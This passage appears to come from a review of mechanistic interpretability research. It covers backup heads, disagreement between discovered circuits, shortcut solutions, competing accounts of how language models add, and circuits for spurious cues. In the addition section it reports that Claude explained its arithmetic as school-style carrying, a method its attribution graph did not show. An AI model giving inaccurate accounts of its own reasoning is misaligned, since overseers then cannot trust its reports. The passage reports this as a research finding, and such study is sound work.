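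Other apparent repair may be a side effect of how layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer just added. The reversal grows or shrinks with the previous layer's contribution. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's reversal, which would look like repair even if the model has no backup. They found that the reversal develops during pretraining, but it was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups in that model's IOI circuit.

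### Should a description include the backups?

Leaving out a backup affects some tests of a description more than others. Suppose a researcher matches an algorithm's only variable, the name to output, to the name movers, and the backups act only when the name movers write nothing. If the researcher swaps in the name movers' activations from a sentence whose answer is "Alice", the model outputs "Alice", as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore be 100% even though the description omits the backups. If the researcher instead deletes the name movers, the description predicts that the model will lose the original answer, "Mary", but the model still outputs it.

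The backups might instead respond whenever "Mary" is missing. They would then compete with the swapped-in "Alice" and could lower the IIA, even if the description is correct for every ordinary run. So a failed swap may reflect the backups' response to the intervention rather than an error in the description of the normal computation.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that would compensate for its loss. They suggest using theories of actual causation, which deal with what caused a particular outcome. For an ordinary IOI sentence, most of the credit would go to the name movers. If the goal is only to explain that output, it is reasonable to describe the backups as minor contributors.

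Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know about its backup components, because deleting the main circuit may leave the behaviour almost intact. Gong and colleagues go further and argue that any causal explanation of a self-repairing model must cover how responsibility for the behaviour shifts between components after damage. Taken literally, this would require a separate account for every set of components that someone might remove. It would also fill the description with effects such as rescaling, which reveal little about how the model solves the task.

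A more practical rule is to state what each backup does and when. For example, the backup name movers copy the name if the name movers haven't done so. Including a backup is most justified when its condition also occurs in undamaged runs, as it seems to for the backup name movers on other text. The label "backup" describes how these heads behave on IOI sentences, and a researcher who started from different text might have classed some of them as name movers.

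## When two analyses find different circuits, are there two mechanisms?

Two analyses of the same behaviour in the same model often find different circuits. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit an analysis finds. The model might have two ways of doing the task, as it does when backup components can take over from the usual ones, or the two analyses might have found different parts of one mechanism. Three studies from 2026 give conflicting interpretations of such differences.

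### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. Each prompt took all its words from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that followed natural frequencies. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. They then measured how far any two circuits overlapped:

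overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference therefore came from repeating the search, so the low overlap between a circuit for rare words and one for common words is weak evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

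The connections that appeared in all five conditions were not enough to do the task well. On their own, they kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC seems to select among several workable paths, so keeping only the connections that appear every time discards parts that the circuits need.

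The researchers also ran a transfer test, which checks whether connections found under one condition help under another. They started with the connections common to all conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.76 on the band where the added connections came from and by 0.73 on the others, or 97% as much. Across the five models this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%, so connections that had looked specific to rare words helped with common words almost as much. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave ratios of 94% to 99%.

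Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that supplied the residual stream at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seems, because the swap worked best late in the network, and in two of the models the best layer was the last one. By then the model has probably found the answer, so the swap mainly shows that the answer has the same form for rare and common words, which could be true even if the model finds it in two different ways.

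### A control with two mechanisms

A test that never detects a difference would also have produced these results. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule required the network to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it, while the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

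Seven networks learned both rules. In six, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged the memorised answers but not copying. So the researchers knew before searching for any circuit that these six networks handled the two rules differently.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 14% for random circuits of the same sizes. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and the transfer ratio was −6%.

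The control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms, but it is an easy case because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two ways of copying that both use attention heads might share many connections and transfer partially. The result for rare and common words therefore rules out a separation as clean as the one in the control, but not a subtler one. ACDC also kept or removed each connection for all positions in the prompt at once, so it could have missed two bands using the same connection at different positions.

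### Single connections and whole components

The result also depends on what the researcher leaves intact when testing a circuit. Suppose a head sends information to five later heads, but the circuit includes only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and ablates the other four, while a component-level test keeps all five because the head belongs to the circuit.

For the connections common to all five conditions, Makou and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the component level in the largest model, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A researcher who used only the component-level test would have thought that these few connections explained the behaviour almost completely, and would have missed how many different sets of connections can produce it.

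Edge-level tests can also give higher scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. When they kept only the circuit's own connections, at the token positions specified for them, the typical score rose well above 100%. The test had probably removed connections that lower the correct name's score, so the high figure doesn't mean the circuit was more accurate than people had thought.

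### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues identified six choices in such a test, including which prompts' activations to use as replacements and whether to ablate at every token position. The same IOI circuit scored above 100% under some reasonable combinations of these choices and below 0% under others. The score was also higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged than when they averaged the logit differences first. The circuit matched the model on average, but scores varied so much between prompts that it did not match on many individual sentences.

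One of their examples shows how a single mechanism can have two correct circuits. In the network compiled to compute the fraction of tokens that are "x", one connection carries only the position of each token. If a researcher replaces its activation with the one from another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection is left out of the circuit. If the researcher instead sets the activation to zero, the network loses the positions and fails, so the connection is included.

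Three discovery methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly only when the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the method. The choice of ablation matters for the indirect object identification (IOI) task too. Zero ablation also tests the parts of the model that decide a name should come next, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences leaves those parts intact. So two researchers who use different ablations may disagree because they are studying slightly different tasks.

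### Seven choices and thousands of circuits

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used circuit discovery for this purpose would submit compatible accounts. The study varied seven choices in the analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published software: the objective used to score connections, the kind of ablation, the contrasting prompts, the metric used to evaluate the circuit, the performance threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed.

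Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most involved and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a widely spread circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59%.

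The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, so most pairs had little in common. The average was 14%, about 45 times the overlap expected between two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed 27% of the time and those from random circuits 42%. Across all the analyses, the order reversed, with statements from the discovered circuits disagreeing 73% of the time and those from random circuits of the same sizes 68%. This reversal is an artefact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP block and so always produces the same statement.

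| Connections in each circuit | Number of analyses | Disagreement between discovered circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, and they do give conflicting answers about which layers matter most. But about 84% of the widely spread circuits pointed to early layers and about 74% of the small ones to late layers, so the answer depended heavily on how many connections the analysis kept. The two statements may also describe different parts of the same computation. In the original account of IOI, some early heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name to the output. Size doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since circuits of the same size still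 differed about the layers 27% of the time.

The study covers one model and one task, and it discarded 52% of the combinations. The discards were uneven, so about half of the remaining circuits came from one of the four evaluation metrics. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Searching for circuits that differ

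In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections, to look for a different one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, even with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 2%. Without the penalty, circuits from different random starts overlapped by 18.5%.

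The two circuits' components overlapped by 64%. This isn't strong evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit used around 70% of all the components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

If GPT-2 had two independent circuits for the task, deleting one should leave the other working. But when Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections were still there. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or what remained of the model interfered with the second circuit. In both cases, the circuits are less independent than their small overlap suggests.

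Other results in the same paper suggest a small common core. Twenty runs with the penalty produced circuits of about 930 connections each, and only 11 connections appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues regard the shrinking overlap as evidence against a core. But a circuit of just those 11 connections gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and twenty random circuits would almost certainly share no connection.

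The researchers reduced the core further to a chain of three connections that gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output. The head is one of two that Wang and colleagues had classified as negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-connection circuit, the head has no input that distinguishes one position from another, so it must attend to all positions equally. A name that occurs twice then gets twice the weight, and the head probably lowers its score more, which would give the right answer. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to the right name and lowers that name's score instead. A circuit can therefore do a task in isolation by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

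Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% for IOI as a whole. They did find separate good circuits for sentences where the right name comes first and for those where it comes second.

The number of circuits found also depends on how closely they must match the model. With another discovery method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6% when the search rewarded only choosing the right name. It rose to 34% when the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The contravariance principle would predict this.

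### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap can both be faithful. The theorem assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer, so two circuits with nearly the same totals give nearly the same scores. If the right answer has a clear lead, it still scores highest despite small differences. With a lead of 3, for instance, it stays ahead even if every score changes by up to 1.4.

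The theorem assumes that the network has no normalisation layers, that the effects of connections add up, and that two matching sets with little overlap exist. It also assumes that pruning changes each score by less than half of the right answer's lead. This last assumption guarantees that both circuits give the same answers as the full model, so the theorem doesn't independently show that they are faithful.

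The paper supports the existence of matching sets with a counting argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of scores, some circuits must produce nearly the same pattern. The argument counts one connection for each attention head and MLP block, which gives 156 connections and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits for GPT-2 small. It allows for at least 2ⁿ patterns, where n is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. Even with two scores per prompt, the patterns outnumber the circuits once there are 78 prompts. Matching sets may still exist then, because similar prompts tend to produce similar scores, but the argument no longer proves it. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the counting argument.

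### Why the studies disagree

| What the researchers varied | Connections per circuit | Overlap | Main test of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | about 400 to 3,600 | 37% to 76% on average between bands | accuracy gained on other bands |
| Seven analytic choices | 10 to 10,000 | 4% for the median pair | agreement on individual sentences |
| Random start, with a penalty for overlap | about 700 to 1,300 for IOI | 4%, or 19% without the penalty | accuracy with everything else set to zero |

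Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from circuit size. Makou and colleagues used one threshold for each model, so the circuits they compared were of similar size. In Mahale's study, a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit with 10 connections can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger one contains it. The sizes Mahale reports imply that one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs. None of these pairs could overlap by more than 4%, so differences in size alone nearly account for the median.

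The smallest of these circuits also performed badly, with an accuracy of about 51%. That is no better than guessing if the test was a choice between the two names, and a circuit that can't do the task is poor evidence about how the model does it.

Mahale's strongest argument against a single mechanism is that the circuits didn't get the same sentences right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

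kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of sentences by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5. In Mahale's study, kappa was 0.015, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

Makou and colleagues reported that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the models above 70 million parameters, but they didn't correct for chance. Their circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% across models. Unrelated circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, almost exactly the range they observed. So kappa might be low in their study too, and the two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to from the raw figures.

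A low kappa also doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Kappa measures whether circuits make the same mistakes, and when accuracy is high there are few mistakes to compare. Some mistakes may come from connections the search happened to leave out. In Makou and colleagues' study, circuits from the same band agreed slightly less often than circuits from different bands, so kappa varied even when the task hadn't changed. Transfer is better evidence because it tests whether parts of one circuit are useful under another condition.

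Changing the ablation or the contrasting prompts can also change the task, as the compiled network showed, and Mahale varied both. Mahale's results are therefore weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms for IOI, though they are good evidence that a company could file very different descriptions of the same model depending on its analyst's choices.

### Tests that would separate one mechanism from several

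The first step is to measure how much circuits differ when the same search is repeated under the same conditions. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches on the same frequency band. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a similar approach for analysis settings. It counts how often each connection appears across many settings and separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings. Such counts can reduce noise, but if a model has two routes, the core may contain only the connections they share.

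For a fair comparison, the analyses should use the same ablation and find circuits of similar size that perform the task well. If circuits from two conditions still differ more than circuits from repeated searches under the same condition, a transfer test can show whether the difference matters. The control should resemble the suspected difference. For example, researchers looking for two ways of copying with attention heads would need a control network known to have two such ways.

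As with the backup heads, we can test whether either route is enough on its own by removing the parts specific to each, first separately and then together. Makou and colleagues say that only this kind of targeted ablation would show whether a model contains separate pathways. They found that the search is unstable and that several sets of connections can do the task, but a model with one mechanism and some spare connections could produce both results.

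These tests could still miss two mechanisms that use the same components. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI sentence by finding which signals cause each head to attend where it does. The circuits fell into clusters. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. In GPT-2 the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording.

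Name order also mattered in two of the other studies. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit was more faithful for one order than for the other, and Chen and colleagues could do without the three-connection core only when they treated the two orders separately. GPT-2 may therefore have two mechanisms for IOI, one for each order. Researchers could test this by taking the signals that Franco and colleagues identified in sentences with one order and inserting them into sentences with the other. If the heads still select the right name, the signals are interchangeable despite their differences. If the heads select the right name only when the inserted signals come from sentences with the same order, the model probably uses two mechanisms in the same heads.

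## How do shortcut solutions mislead the matching?

The word "shortcut" has two meanings in this research. A parallel shortcut gives the right answer on every input but takes fewer consecutive steps than the expected algorithm, so a network that uses one can fail the tests for that algorithm even though its method is sound. A statistical shortcut is a rule that works on familiar inputs and fails on others, and a network that uses one can pass tests for an algorithm it doesn't run.

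### Combining steps in parallel

Parity is the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious algorithm reads one token at a time and keeps a state, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Tracking shuffled cups can also be done by a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input. Such a machine takes 100 consecutive steps to read 100 tokens, but a transformer may have only a few layers.

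*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. For parity, one layer is enough. An attention head that attends equally to every token computes their average, which is 3/4 in the example. The average and the sequence length together give the number of 1s, which is 3, and the MLP block only has to classify 3 as odd.

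A more general method works out the joint effect of two neighbouring tokens without knowing the state before them. In parity, for example, two 1s in a row leave any state unchanged. A transformer can combine tokens in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so ten rounds cover 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every machine with a finite number of states. For many of these machines, though probably not for one that tracks five cups being shuffled, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the input length.

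Suppose a researcher tests the obvious algorithm on a one-layer parity network that outputs the state after every token. A probe decodes each state perfectly, but the network doesn't use the state after the second token to compute the state after the fourth. Take 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source. After two tokens, the state is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. If we swap in the 0, the algorithm predicts a final state of 0, but the network still counts three 1s and outputs 1. On random sequences, the two states differ half the time, and the network fails all of those swaps. Its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 50%, no better than guessing. The researcher might conclude that the network has no systematic method, but a test that swapped the count would have succeeded.

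Liu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate 19 machines on sequences of 100 tokens. For every machine, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The researchers mostly did not work out which shortcut each network had learned, and their proofs describe several incompatible ones. In one task, a walker moves along a line with a wall at each end. Some attention heads picked out the moments when the walker had reached a wall, as the proof for that task suggested.

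The parity shortcut is correct only if the MLP block handles every possible count, but the number of 1s in 100 random bits is nearly always between 35 and 65. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s or made the sequences longer, accuracy fell, and the networks did badly on counts that were rare in training. A parallel shortcut that a network has only partly learned is therefore also a statistical one. Recurrent networks, which update a state at each token, stayed perfectly accurate, as did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states and attend mainly to recent tokens. "Count the 1s and check whether the count is odd" thus describes the shallow networks well on familiar sequences, but their second step is closer to a table of counts than to a general rule.

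Networks can also learn different parallel methods for the same task. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports two in language models trained to track permutations. Some models combined the permutations in parallel across layers. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a parallel method for the rest of the answer. Models of the first kind tended to generalise better, so a description should specify which parallel method the model uses.

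### Three accounts of addition

Researchers disagree about whether language models add with an algorithm or with a collection of narrow rules, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into these two camps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue for narrow rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They used activation patching to find circuits for the four basic operations in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. On problems that Llama 3 8B solved correctly, its circuits kept 96% of the model's performance. Most of the computation happened in MLP blocks, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough.

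Many of these neurons followed recognisable rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they make 158 the highest-scoring number. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems usually fell by less.

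The rules were less useful for predicting mistakes, since knowing which rules cover a problem doesn't tell a researcher whether the model will solve it. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems the model got wrong to have too few neurons with a matching rule, but on average these had more than the problems it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower.

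In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, starting with how the models represent numbers. They found that a number's activations are close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line represents the number's size, and the circle that repeats every 10 numbers represents its last digit.

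To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and patching in only the activation's nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.13. They concluded that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm, adding angles on each circle. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the step that would distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm or another method that produces the same sum.

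Anthropic researchers published a third account in 2025, based on attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another works like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same table entry helped the model work out a journal's year of publication, and when the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the answer changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying a 1, which did not appear in the graph.

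### Do the accounts conflict?

| Account | Models | Problems | Main causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many heuristics | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama | remove neurons that match a rule |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | patch in the fitted helix |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | suppress or swap features |

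The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it fits the circle of 10. The rough-size path does a similar job to the helix's line and its largest circle. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons follow independent rules or are parts of one method.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found evidence that some of these apparent heuristics are parts of one method. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons sum to a direction representing 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing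 all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Each group computes the sum on its own circle, though someone who looked at the neurons one at a time could reasonably call them heuristics.

The interpretability company Goodfire works through 6 + 8 in *a geometric calculator*. On the circle of 5, where 6 and 8 are at positions 1 and 3, the model adds 1 and 3 to get 4. On the circle of 10, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which has the same position as 4. Only the larger circles separate 14 from 4, while the smaller ones help to separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

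To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Llama also represents the months on a circle of 12, so the researchers tested whether it finds the answer by moving around that circle. They couldn't find the circle at the place where the model combines the two inputs. When they patched the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14 (or sometimes 114) and never named a month. A researcher who had found only the circle could have wrongly concluded that the model uses it to calculate the answer.

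This doesn't settle how language models add in general. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and probably missed some neurons with long periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. Claude also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which circles don't describe well. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls a mechanism that combines methods in this way an "interacting plurality". The description seems fair, but it yields no predictions until someone specifies the parts.

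None of these accounts has a separate step that carries a 1. Llama 3.1 8B could be getting the last digit and the overall size without a carry variable, which may be why no method in the benchmark *MIB* reliably found one in the model.

Longer sums may need something like a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. They defined a "carry potential", a continuous version of the carry. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the carry, 1. In the model's last layer, activations for columns with the same total lay along a path ordered by this potential. Errors were most common where the potential was close to a whole number, where a small disturbance could change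 the carry by 1.

A description that uses an ordinary whole-number carry would therefore match the model on most sums but miss the cause of its typical mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the last layer, which show more about what that layer contains than about how the model computed it. But Wen and colleagues also used the decoded signals to correct many of the model's wrong answers.

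Researchers can judge whether a heuristic is a good description by comparing it with the correct rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for quantity comparisons, such as whether 2 kilometres is longer than 300 metres. The correct rule converts both lengths to the same unit, while a heuristic might use only the numbers or only the units. The researchers derived their candidates from the task, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had looked for patterns in neurons. They scored each candidate by how well it predicted the model's answers and by its IIA under distributed alignment search, so heuristics and algorithms can be compared directly.

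### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

Even a description that does well on such tests may hold only for the inputs used in them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket sequences and code completion, then simplified them by reducing the dimensions of their activations or grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on data that tested systematic generalisation.

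For example, suppose a model uses one direction to record how deeply brackets are nested, and a second direction only for depths above ten. If the test strings rarely go that deep, removing the second direction barely changes the test results, and the simplified model looks faithful until someone tests it on deeper strings.

In some cases the original model generalised and the simplified one failed, while in others the simplified model generalised better. The second result is easier to misread, because a simplified model that follows the expected rule more consistently than the original may look like a successful explanation, even though it would lead a researcher to expect correct answers where the original model makes mistakes.

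Averages can hide failures on ordinary inputs too. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. It ran each circuit alone by replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from another input. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) failed on a significant fraction of sentences, most severely when the object being given was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The three-step description of IOI doesn't mention this object, so it gives no reason to expect that the choice of object would matter.

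A second circuit predicted the next parameter in a program's documentation. When the replacement input had a parameter called "file", the circuit sometimes predicted "file" even though the original input didn't contain that word. The parts outside the circuit were evidently still influencing the answer. Testing with a single average activation could have hidden this, because an average contains little information about any one parameter name.

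No finite set of tests can rule out every such failure. In the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, commenters showed how to take any description that fits a network on a list of inputs and construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on the next one. The post's author replied that researchers should think harder about the assumptions that would make their methods reasonable. A statistical shortcut can violate one such assumption, that a network will behave on new inputs much as it does on familiar ones.

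### Circuits for spurious cues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as misleading cues with a known effect on a model's classification. They found attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the names' effect. The description "read the review, then judge it" would therefore be wrong for these cases, even when the label is right.

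In medical imaging, most of the evidence is still about behaviour. For example, earlier researchers showed that COVID-19 classifiers relied on traces of how a hospital had taken the X-ray. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the heads behind such bias in a chest X-ray model, and says that nobody had previously reported a circuit for a spurious cue in a medical vision transformer.

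*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for spurious cues in an image classifier. It flags a feature if the circuit connects it strongly to a category but the two are rarely active together in unbiased images. For example, it would flag a flower feature that strongly promoted "hummingbird" if flowers seldom appeared with hummingbirds in those images. The search doesn't need people to label the cues in advance, but it could also flag a rare but genuine sign of a category, so someone still has to check the results.

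Removing spurious cues from a circuit can make it a worse description of the network. *Certified Circuits* leaves out components whose place in the circuit changes when the example inputs change slightly. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, many of the excluded neurons responded to hands and wrists, while the remaining ones responded to watch faces and dials. The new circuit was 34% smaller and 26% more accurate, which makes it a better watch detector, but if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network has to include them.

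### Which inputs expose a shortcut?

The most useful inputs are those on which the shortcut and the expected algorithm give different answers. Suppose every positive review in a dataset names one actor and every negative review names another. The wrong description can then pass the test, as in the puzzle about two inputs that are always equal, because a network that uses only the name can reach an IIA of 100% for a variable that represents the reviewer's opinion. A negative review that names the first actor separates the two explanations, since the shortcut would label it positive.

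Patching misses components that carry only what the contrasting inputs share, so the search for the circuit also needs both pairs of reviews that differ only in the name and pairs that differ only in the opinion.

This works only if someone suspects the cue. Otherwise, researchers can look for the inputs on which a circuit fails worst, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did, or find a circuit with one version of the prompts and test it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach and compares each loss of faithfulness with the variation that comes from choosing different test prompts. With 200 prompts per version, the median variation was 5.6 percentage points, so a loss smaller than that is weak evidence of a shortcut. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the variation was about 122 points. On that task, the model scored almost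 the same with every component ablated as it did intact, so the circuit had almost no behaviour to explain.
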